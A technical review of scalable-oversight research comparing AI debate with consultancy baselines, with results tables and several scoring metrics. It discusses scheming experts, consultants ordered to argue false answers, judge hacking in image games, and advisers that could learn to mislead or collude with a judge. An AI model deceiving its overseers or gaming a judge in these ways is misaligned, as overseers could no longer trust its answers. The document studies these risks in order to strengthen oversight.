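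Judges would behave differently, though. The New York judges were wary because a consultant was as likely to be wrong as right. A judge used to an adviser that is nearly always right will probably question it less, so h will rise and d will fall. More verdicts will be correct, but the judge may catch a smaller share of the errors, and the reward for being right may shrink. In that respect, assigned consultancy could make supervision without an opponent look better than it would be in practice.

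The kind of wrong answer also matters. A consultant ordered to defend a wrong answer may know it is wrong and has to invent a case. A model that makes a mistake of its own usually has some reason for it, and that reason may persuade the judge too. Judges caught 87% of GPT-4's assigned lies, but this is weak evidence of how often they would catch its honest mistakes. Assigned consultancy is a worst case only when the consultant is good at deception, as the New York debaters were. The 2023 version of GPT-4 was not, though a newer model would probably be a better liar.

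This seems the more serious problem, because experimenters have no measurements of realistic errors and so can't correct for unrealistic ones by reweighting. If the proportion of errors is unrealistic, they can report h and d and let readers choose q.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues proposed a way to test for dishonesty without assigning it. The experimenters would train a consultant to be convincing, with a tiny bonus for giving a bad answer. If the judge rewards honesty, the bonus will be too small to matter and the consultant will learn to give right answers. If the judge is about as easy to convince of wrong answers as right ones, the bonus will lead the consultant to give wrong ones. The test could show whether a model that stayed honest during training did so because the judge rewarded honesty or by luck.

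The commenter also suggested a version that needs fewer resources, in which the consultant writes eight arguments for each answer and submits the one the judge finds most convincing. This assumes that the consultant can predict the judge perfectly, which the commenter thought unrealistic for the models of the time.

### Turning the ten points into labels

If judges' errors are independent, the New York result implies a saving of about three to one. The majority of three judges, each holding a separate consultancy on the same question, would be right 83% of the time, almost the same as one judge after a debate. At that study's average lengths, the three consultancies total about 12,000 characters of argument, and the debate about 3,600. If the judges tended to make the same mistakes, the saving would be larger.

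Assigning the adviser an answer requires a team to pick a wrong answer for every question and pay judges to listen to a model defend it half the time. A team without debate would more likely have the model give its own answer and ask the judge whether to accept it, so a realistic estimate of the labels saved has to start from that procedure.

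## Comparing debate with an adviser who chooses its own answer

Open consultancy, in which the adviser picks the answer it will defend, needs only one model, so debate has to outperform it to justify using a second.

### Roger's case for open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should use this baseline instead of assigned consultancy. He assumed that the expert knows more than the judge and may be scheming, that is, trying to mislead the people who oversee it. During training, the expert picks a side and writes a justification, and its reward is the probability the judge gives to that side being right. After training, the team no longer needs the judge and takes the expert's choice as the final answer.

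Roger argues that letting a possible schemer choose its answer is less reckless than it seems, because training for convincingness limits what it can choose. Let c_c be how convincing the expert can be when it argues for the correct answer, and c_i the same for the incorrect answer. An expert that maximises its reward picks the correct answer whenever c_c > c_i, whatever it would prefer to do. Assigned consultancy needs the same inequality to beat chance. If the two quantities are equal, a schemer can pick the wrong answer without losing reward, while assigned consultancy is still right half the time. Roger notes that a team that knew the quantities were equal for a question could do just as well by tossing a coin.

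He also argued that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is noisy. Suppose the correct answer's convincingness varies around ε and the incorrect answer's around −ε, both with standard deviation σ, and the expert can't predict the variation. If seeing the two arguments together changes nothing, debate picks the correct answer with probability

Φ(√2 ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ε is a tenth of σ, this is 56%. An open consultant does best on average by always arguing for the correct answer, so once trained it is right every time.

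That perfect score takes many labels. In this example the average rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 0.2σ, and it takes about 200 verdicts on each kind of answer before the difference is twice its standard error. Roger forecast a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on the QuALITY stories, on the similar condition that the expert learned by reinforcement learning without tricks to make the judge's verdicts easier to fit.

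Debate training can also average out noise. A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments replied to *Open consultancy* that a model rewarded for winning debates would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win. A fair test would then compare open consultancy with a debate-trained model that picks its own answer. Roger agreed that debate has this benefit when used as a reward. His noise argument therefore supports using a trained policy rather than a single verdict, but it doesn't justify removing the opponent.

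Roger's other argument is that an expert that chooses its own answer can reason first. Suppose a question depends on a long calculation with an unpredictable result. An expert with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, since half the time it would support the other side. An expert that can choose will calculate first and then defend the result. Roger thought debaters could do this too.

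Khan, the first author of the 2024 study of debates about stories, questioned whether c_c exceeds c_i in consultancy at all. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them would accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, so accepting one means rejecting the other. Roger accepted that with very smart AIs, open consultancy will probably do worse than debate, because how arguments answer each other often matters. He thought only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

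Training the judge requires further supervision. A judge who learns that the expert is usually right may give it the maximum reward every time, and the expert then stops learning. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each case as if the expert had been assigned its side at random. To teach the judge this, the team needs similar questions with known answers and a consultant that argues for randomly chosen sides. Those known answers are also labels, so a fair count of the supervision used by open consultancy has to include them.

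### How the adviser's accuracy enters the score

As before, the judge's accuracy is qh + (1 − q)d, where q is the share of questions on which the adviser is right. Suppose the judge's accuracy is 95% when the adviser is right (h) and 45% when the adviser is wrong (d). With assigned answers, q is 50% and overall accuracy is 70%. With an adviser that chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The judge has not improved and still misses 55% of the wrong answers.

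A judge who accepted every answer would also score 90%. In every hundred questions, the first judge wrongly rejects 4.5 right answers and correctly rejects 4.5 wrong ones, so checking leaves accuracy unchanged. However, 94% of the answers the first judge accepts are right, compared with 90% if every answer were accepted, and a right answer earns the reward 40 percentage points more often than a wrong one.

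Suppose that debate gives 84% accuracy whether the model's own answer is right or wrong. Debate is then 14 points more accurate than assigned consultancy and six points less accurate than open consultancy. In both comparisons, the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is 68 points with debate and 40 with consultancy. An experimenter who reports only overall accuracy can therefore reverse the result by changing who picks the consultant's answer.

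### Accuracy when the model has chosen wrongly

Kenton and colleagues included open consultancy in their 2024 study, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser. They had already run consultancies for both answers to every question, so they used those in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave by itself. The judges had no indication that the adviser was arguing for the answer it would have given by itself.

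They used the same method for what they called open debate. The debater whose side matched Gemini's own answer became the protagonist, and the other debater had to oppose it. Every debate has one protagonist, so this relabelling hardly changes debate's overall accuracy, but it allows a separate score for the questions where Gemini would have chosen wrongly.

| Questions | Gemini's own accuracy | Overall judge accuracy | Judge accuracy when Gemini chose wrongly |
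|---|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from judge | 88% | Higher with open consultancy | Much higher with open debate |
| Text, nothing hidden | 84% | About equal for the strongest judge, higher with open consultancy for weaker judges | Much higher with open debate |
| Text and images | 71% | About equal | Much higher with open debate |

Debate was somewhat worse when Gemini had chosen correctly. Gemini chose correctly on most questions, so those losses could outweigh debate's gains on the rest.

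The overall results changed after publication. Roger pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher by trusting the consultant, and Kenton and colleagues then looked for a bug and found that their code had used the weak judge's own answer, rather than Gemini's, to decide which side the consultant would have chosen. The revision of 11 July 2024 reported higher accuracy for open consultancy, with weak judges scoring about as well as Gemini did alone. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would get the same score, so it is very weak evidence of how well the judges supervised.

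Kenton and colleagues report that judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. The training signal would then do little to correct the model's mistakes, and they warn that it could even amplify those mistakes. This finding is the best evidence for debate in their study, but it rests on few errors. With 128 questions in each set, the percentages correspond to about 46 wrong choices with a hidden article, 102 on visible text and 37 with images.

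The equal acceptance rates also don't show what a model would learn, because they compare right answers on questions Gemini found easy with wrong answers on questions it found hard. That depends on whether the model would get more reward on the same hard question by switching to the right answer. This is Roger's inequality again, and the assigned consultancies can be used to test it because they include arguments for both answers to each question.

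The same data show that the reweighting formula overestimates accuracy if d comes from an experiment with assigned answers. Judges were about equally accurate in both kinds of consultancy when the model argued for the right answer, but they caught fewer wrong answers when the model had chosen them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. In the earlier example, lowering d from 45% to 20% reduces overall accuracy only from 90% to 87.5% but shrinks the reward gap from 40 points to 15.

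Roger wasn't surprised that open consultancy did badly when the model held a false belief. In a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues, he described it as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. On that view, the right measure is policy accuracy after training. Kenton and colleagues replied that they were interested in the feedback a consultant would receive, so they scored the judge's verdicts. Scoring verdicts is also right when the question is about label quality.

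### A critic that may agree

An opponent who must always disagree will argue against right answers as well as wrong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed this requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic from the same model reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then write two rounds of speeches, each without seeing the other's speech for that round, and a weaker judge marks the solution right or wrong. In the open consultancy baseline, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

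The judge could always see the whole problem. The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, in which a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. The gains below are in macro-F1, multiplied by 100. Macro-F1 averages one score for how the judge handles right solutions and another for how it handles wrong ones. Commenters disputed this choice of metric.

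| Task | Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

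Only the three large gains are statistically significant. The experiment was big enough that gains of more than about three to five points would probably have shown up in the other two pairings. These results are much better for debate than the 2024 results on visible problems, and the adviser in the baseline was free to defend its own answer.

Most of the Qwen3.5-35B judge's improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. When it saw the critic's opening as well as the solution, it accepted wrong programs 35 percentage points less often and right ones slightly more often. Opus 4.5, by contrast, had rejected many right answers without the critic, and the critic's opening raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong ones by about nine.

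### The gap between critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. It is not enough for the debaters to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because they had that advantage in all five pairings.

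The two pairings that didn't benefit met neither condition. The critic was no better than the judge with gpt-oss, and less than a point better with the weaker Qwen pair. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges in the three successful pairings did their own checking in at least 78% of cases, with or without a critic.

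There are only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis. Part of it also nearly restates the result. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic itself, so their gain over judging the solution alone had to be about as large as the gap between the critic's score and their unaided score. A team could have got labels of about the same quality by using the critic's opinion without the judge, but it would then have no check on a critic that learned to mislead.

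The June 2026 version of the post *When does debate help a weak judge* says that the judge is probably accepting the critic's answer without checking it much of the time. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it put in the right category) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from question difficulty, since critics get harder questions wrong more often. But the drop fits poorly with the idea that successful judges check everything for themselves. In every pairing, the critic and judge also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

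Changing the judge or its instructions greatly affected debate's lead. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts on Qwen3.5-122B's code with a larger judge, and with a simpler prompt that no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own check. The scores are macro-F1.

| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain over open consultancy |
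|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 |

With the simpler prompt, debate's score barely moved, while the baselines rose. About half of debate's original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at assessing a proposer alone. Elasky and colleagues accept 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for that pairing. They did not repeat this check on the logic puzzles, so the gains there could also depend on the prompt. The simpler prompt isn't always better, since it lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every condition.

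### Leaving out the rebuttals or adding a consultant

The critic's opening accounted for the whole benefit. In the successful pairings, a judge that saw only the solution and that opening gave the same verdict as it did after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A team that wants one label for each solution can therefore skip the later speeches, which leaves the judge less to read. Rebuttals might still help a model learn during training, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

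They also asked whether a second consultant would help as much as a critic. In their version, two consultants independently write and defend their own solutions, and the judge gives a verdict on each. The two may well agree, whereas in the usual form of double consultancy each consultant argues for a different answer.

The main text says that doubling the consultancy "does not close the gap to debate" and gives differences of +0.021 (p = 0.24) for the larger Qwen pair and −0.056 (p = 0.003) for the smaller one. These differences are easy to misread as debate's score minus the score with two consultants, which would mean that debate had no significant lead with the larger pair and did worse with the smaller.

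According to the appendix, the differences are the score with two consultants minus the score with one. With the larger pair, macro-F1 was 0.695 with one consultant and 0.717 with two. Debate scored 0.833 in the main experiment, about 12 points higher than two consultants. Comparing the two runs is reasonable because the single-consultant score is almost the same in both.

With the smaller pair, adding a second consultant lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638. The single consultant had scored 0.741 in the main results, so comparing debate with two consultants across runs is less reliable for this pair. The p-values apply only to the difference between one and two consultants. To test debate against two consultants, Elasky and colleagues would need to compare them directly on the same problems.

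### When the judge sees only the answer

Answer-only judging, which Elasky and colleagues call opening-only consultancy, is simpler still. Like debate, it needs one verdict per solution, but the judge has less to read.

The June version of *When does debate help a weak judge* added mathematics problems and gave scores for all the conditions. Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate beat full open consultancy. Subtracting the answer-only scores from the debate scores instead gives different results. Differences are in points of macro-F1, calculated from rounded scores.

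| Task | Debater and judge | Debate minus open consultancy | Debate minus answer-only | Open consultancy minus answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | +14.0 | +18.7 | +4.7 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | +15.8 | +15.2 | −0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | +15.5 | +4.9 | −10.6 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | +6.4 | −0.4 | −6.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −5.0 | −8.4 |
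| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | +14.1 | +17.2 | +3.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | +1.4 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.2 |

On mathematics with the larger Qwen pair, about two-thirds of debate's lead over open consultancy disappears, and with gpt-oss the whole 6.4-point lead disappears. Elasky and colleagues report intervals of about three points either side for similar mathematics comparisons, so the 4.9-point gain is probably real and the 0.4-point loss is not distinguishable from zero. Without the rebuttals, the 4.9-point gain would have been 6.8 points.

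Debate keeps its large lead on both sets of logic results and on code with the larger Qwen pair. In two of those three cases, answer-only judging is the easier baseline to beat. Neither baseline is always harder to beat, so an experimenter should run both and compare debate with the better of the two.

The last column shows how the consultant's speeches affected the judge. On mathematics, they lowered the score in all three pairings. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that full consultancy led judges to agree with wrong solutions much more often than either debate or answer-only judging did. In their pilot mathematics runs, they prompted the proposer to show its work step by step. If the later runs did the same, the judge had most of the relevant reasoning before the speeches began, and the speeches mainly added persuasion.

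Advocacy like this can make labels worse while raising their overall accuracy. In an invented example, a judge who sees only the solution accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After a confident defence, the judge accepts 92% of right solutions and 65% of wrong ones. If the model is right three-quarters of the time, the judge's accuracy rises from 75% to almost 78%. But the reward gap between right and wrong solutions falls from 40 points to 27.

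Comparing debate only with open consultancy therefore risks crediting the critic with undoing damage that the consultant caused. The team could have avoided that damage simply by not asking for the speeches.

Answer-only judging also did much better than debate in an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of the incorrect programs after debate but only 30% when they saw the programs alone. Elasky and colleagues blame faulty specifications and tests, and found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. In one task, a date range from 1 to 10 January included both ends, but the test required nine dates instead of ten. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's correct verdict counted as an error.

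Faulty answers like this can make good supervision look bad, so the explanation is plausible. But the researchers looked for flaws after a result that was bad for debate, and the flaws may not explain the whole 60-point difference. Rerunning both conditions on the repaired tasks would show how much they explain.

### Whether this is still debate

In a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge*, Michael objected that a critic who may agree isn't an adversary. He said the design sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra machinery attached.

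Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate is not adversarial and called it collaborative. They want to train models both in this form and in the zero-sum form that Michael studied. In their proposed reward scheme, when the models disagree, one gains and the other loses. When the models agree, neither gets a reward if the solution is right, and both lose if it is wrong.

Michael's objection limits what the results can show. The critics were not trained to win, and their mistakes were mostly missed errors rather than invented objections. The experiments therefore support the claim that an independent check by a stronger model can improve a weak judge's labels, but they don't show that the labels would stay good once the critic had learned what persuades the judge.

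Allowing the critic to agree also makes it harder to save labels. The team can penalise two models for agreeing on a wrong solution only if it finds out that the solution is wrong. Checking it against a correct answer uses up a label. If the team relies on the judge instead, the judge has to find the error with no one pointing it out, after two stronger models have agreed that the solution is correct.

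## Comparisons that give both sides the same content and computation

A judge in a debate usually reads two cases, while a judge in a consultancy reads one. For the same number of rounds, debate also takes twice as many model calls and often produces more text. If judges are more accurate after a debate, the debaters may have exposed each other's errors, or the judges might have done just as well with two separate cases or more evidence.

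Carro et al. and Michael et al. compared debate with assigned consultancy. Their consultancy judges heard only one side, so these comparisons don't show whether the contest between debaters mattered.

If two separate cases work as well as a debate, a team can have models write the cases in parallel and doesn't need to train models to argue with each other.

### Three versions of consultancy

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael divided the difference between debate and consultancy into steps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue about the QuALITY stories, which the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on people's verdicts from the New York and Khan experiments. The test used 433 questions.

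Every speaker gave two speeches. In a debate, both sides wrote their opening speeches simultaneously, read each other's, and then wrote again. The researchers compared this with three kinds of consultancy:

- Single consultancy is assigned consultancy without questions from the judge.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses two single consultancies separately, one for each answer, and the experimenters average the resulting probabilities.
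- In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together and gives one verdict.

The accuracies below are averages over checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at different points in training.

| Procedure | Speeches per verdict | Judge sees both cases together | Speakers see each other's openings | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 2 | No | No | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 4, in two separate readings | No | No | 72% |
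| Double consultancy | 4 | Yes | No | 75% |
| Debate | 4 | Yes | Yes | 77% |

Averaging the two readings helps because it cancels a judge's general tendency to believe or doubt consultants. Suppose a judge gives the consultant's answer an 80% chance of being right when it is right, and a 60% chance when it is wrong. In single consultancy, this judge accepts both answers and is correct half the time. A 60% chance for the wrong answer leaves 40% for the right one. The average for the right answer is therefore (80 + 40)/2 = 60%, and the ensembled verdict is correct. If every question went this way, accuracy would rise from 50% to 100% with the same judge and the same speeches.

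Before fine-tuning, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the Arnesen experiment agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Fine-tuning was meant to correct this credulity, which may be why ensembling added only four points.

Letting the judge read the cases together added another three points, presumably because the judge could compare a strong quotation for one answer directly with a weak one for the other. Seven of the nine points by which debate beat single consultancy therefore required no exchange between the speakers.

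The choice of baseline also changes the implied saving in labels. Suppose the judge's errors are random and training averages them out. If p is judge accuracy, the number of verdicts needed to tell right answers from wrong ones with a given confidence is proportional to

p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)².

The numerator measures the noise in a verdict, and 2p − 1 is the reward gap between right and wrong answers. The formula gives 1.68 for single consultancy, 0.75 for double consultancy and 0.61 for debate. Single consultancy would need about 2.8 times as many verdicts as debate, but double consultancy only about 1.2 times.

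### Whether rebuttal explains the last two points

Arnesen and colleagues designed double consultancy so that comparing it with debate would measure the value of refutation, including both the debaters' ability to refute each other and the weight the judge gives to their refutations. The comparison does not isolate refutation, because the speakers also had different training. The researchers trained the debaters to win against an opponent, but trained the consultants only to win single consultancies. They evaluated those same consultants in ensembled and double consultancy without training any model for either procedure.

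The two-point difference could therefore come from the training or from the exchange of speeches. To separate these two causes, the researchers trained new models that gave only one speech each. Debaters with one speech can't reply to each other, so the judge sees the same format in debate and double consultancy. Only the speakers' training differs between the two.

At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. The judge also did as well after one speech per side as after two. Most of debate's small advantage over double consultancy therefore seems to come from what the models learned in training, with little or none from rebuttal.

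By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the model they started from. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The two procedures therefore showed the judge different amounts of evidence, even though they had the same number of speeches. A cleaner test of rebuttal would have the trained debaters write their second speeches without seeing the opponent's opening speech.

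In preliminary work with older models and one speech per side, the same researchers had found no significant difference between debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38). They expected interaction to help in longer debates, but adding a second speech showed no such benefit, perhaps because an 8-billion-parameter model is poor at refutation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used much stronger models in its coding and logic experiments and also found no benefit from speeches after the critic's opening.

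Debate's lead was larger on difficult questions. The researchers called a question easy if the debate model, before its self-play training, chose to defend the right answer, which it did 66% of the time.

| Procedure | Judge accuracy, easy questions | Judge accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
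| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Nearly all of debate's advantage over double consultancy comes from the hard questions, where a model most needs correction. This is encouraging for debate, but there are only about 147 hard questions. The standard error of one checkpoint's accuracy on them is about four percentage points, and averaging over checkpoints removes only part of that uncertainty because every checkpoint was tested on the same questions.

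### Choosing what an image judge sees

Experimenters can match evidence more exactly with images, because they can count the pixels the judge sees. In the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, two debaters saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in total, and the judge, a small image classifier, chose the claim that better fitted those pixels. The liar could try all nine false digits and won if any succeeded.

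The comparison was with randomly selected pixels, the kind on which Irving and colleagues had trained the judge.

| Pixels shown | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Honest debater's win rate | Win rate if the liar need not name a digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Random selection controls for the number of pixels but not for skill in choosing them. The debaters ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move to find pixels that would sway the judge. A single adviser with the same search might also have done much better than random selection, but Irving and colleagues did not test one. Their result shows that honest debaters usually win this game, but not whether the judge needs two debaters.

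A follow-up posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 makes that comparison. The experimenters divided each image into 36 squares, and the judge saw four of them under every procedure. In consultancy, one agent names a class, such as the digit 7, and reveals the four squares that make the judge most confident in it. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four squares to make the judge less confident in the first agent's class.

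The experimenters used three standard image sets, MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They also made a "whitened" version of each, without the simple statistical differences between classes. They mainly measured how often the first agent named the correct class, which is a form of policy accuracy because the agent would give that answer in use.

They began with a frozen judge, trained only on random squares, and varied how hard the agents optimised against it. An agent ranked its options and picked at random from the best few. At full optimisation pressure, it always took the best one. At zero pressure, the squares were random, and the agent named the class that the judge favoured on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four squares. The debate column shows the version where the agents took turns revealing one square each.

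| Images | Zero pressure | Consultancy, full pressure | Debate, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

At full pressure, the consultant found rare sets of squares that made the judge confident in the wrong class, a simple case of judge hacking. An opponent who controlled half the squares could usually prevent this, and debate beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points. But even at its best level of pressure, debate beat averaging the judge's opinion over random squares by at most 2.9 points.

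The experimenters then trained judges to predict the correct class from the squares the agents chose. Each procedure could check the same number of candidate choices, 1,296 per image. When the judge could also see the agents' claims, consultancy scored 94.4% on MNIST and 75.5% on whitened FashionMNIST. Debates in which each agent moved once scored 93.4% to 94.1% on MNIST and 75.4% to 76.2% on whitened FashionMNIST, depending on the scoring rule. Debates with two moves each scored about six to ten points lower than consultancy, and the experimenters couldn't explain why.

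They also trained judges that did not know which agent had revealed which square. Withholding this information changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction, so the judges were making little use of the fact that the agents were competing. Once a judge had learned to allow for a consultant's tricks, adding an opponent helped little.

Training the judge in this way requires correct answers as labels. An opponent who limits judge hacking could be valuable to a team with few labels. In these experiments, though, averaging over random evidence protected the judge about as well without an opponent. The experimenters doubt that such averaging would work elsewhere, since random lines from a book would rarely help a judge answer a question about it.

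### Two advisers who can change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept two advisers but removed the contest between them in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. The advisers first answered difficult multiple-choice questions independently. The researchers then used the 620 disagreements in which one adviser was right.

In debate, each adviser defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, each adviser identified the crux (the claim or step the dispute depended on), reconsidered its confidence, and either kept its answer or adopted the other adviser's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns. In double consultancy, each adviser wrote five turns of argument. The judge could read the whole question under every procedure.

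The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which averaged 19.6% accuracy when they answered alone. The table gives averages over both judges and three sets of questions.

| Advisers | Stronger adviser's first answer | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
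| Overall | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, and double consultancy beat debate by 7.8. Disagreement resolution also beat double consultancy in 9 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, while debate did so in only four. Jiang and colleagues write that both interactive procedures generally outperformed double consultancy, but their results support this only for disagreement resolution. Separate cases were usually more useful to these judges than cases in which the advisers attacked each other.

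Debate's scores are low enough to raise doubts about how well it was set up. Choosing between the two advisers' answers at random would score 50%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.7% after debates between one pair of advisers and 32.6% after debates between the other pair. To score that badly, a judge must either favour the wrong side or pick answers that neither adviser proposed. Better instructions might have helped with either problem.

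The judge also had little to decide in disagreement resolution, because the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on how often the advisers agreed on the correct answer. Always taking the stronger adviser's first answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than disagreement resolution, although a team would need some labels to know which adviser was stronger.

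Jiang and colleagues also tested a balanced sample in which each adviser was right about half the time, so always following one of them would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% and debate 42%. The discussion moved advisers towards the truth, at least when both were trying to find it.

Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are cooperative and did not train any models on the verdicts. If a judge accepts whatever two advisers agree on, training on the verdicts could teach the advisers to agree whether or not they are right.

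To test how the judge's ability affected the results, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair. They ranked the three judges on each question set by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. Judges almost always accept an agreed answer, so their ability should hardly affect disagreement resolution. The results probably reversed because stronger judges benefit more from debates.

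This would mean that a contest helps only judges who can follow it, which is plausible but depends on a fragile ranking of the judges. Alone on the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.6% and Gemma-3-4B 26.2%, a difference of two questions in 126. The researchers left the other pair of advisers out of this analysis because the judges barely differed in ability on that pair's questions.

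### What to match

No single baseline matches debate in every respect. Ensembled consultancy uses the same number of speeches but requires two readings from the judge. Disagreement resolution has the same limit on turns but often stops early. An experimenter therefore needs several baselines to rule out other explanations before attributing a result to the contest itself. For a claim about labels, the number of verdicts and the judge's time matter most, because the team hopes to save both.

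| What to match | How to match it | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown | Give the judge a case for each answer, with equal amounts of quotation or equal numbers of image squares | Debate revealed more of the hidden material |
| Tokens | Give both procedures the same total length of argument | The judge had more text to work from |
| Model calls | Let the baseline spend the same number of calls on extra speeches, repeated verdicts or a search for better arguments | Extra computation found better arguments or averaged out errors |
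| Judge time | Give judges the same number of minutes per question, or the same allowance for reasoning if they are models | Judges did better because they thought for longer |
| Prompt tuning | Put equal effort into the instructions for every procedure, then repeat the comparison with different wording | Poor instructions held the baseline back |

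## Scoring the judge's verdicts

How the experimenter scores the verdicts can determine which of two procedures wins, even when both use the same evidence, computation and judge time. One-sided advice makes many judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. This raises some scores, lowers some and barely changes others.

### Four outcomes and five scores

A judge who accepts or rejects proposed answers produces four kinds of outcome.

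| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Answer is wrong | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

As before, h is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, d is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and q is the share of answers that are right. Five scores are in common use:

- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), which equals qh + (1 − q)d.
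- Balanced accuracy is (h + d) / 2, so right and wrong answers count equally however many there are of each.
- Youden's J is h + d − 1. It is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge, and it always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one.
- Macro-F1 is the average of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which scores the handling of right answers, and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN), which scores the handling of wrong ones.
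- The Matthews correlation coefficient is (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]. It is the correlation between an answer being right and the judge accepting it, and researchers have also tracked it during debate training.

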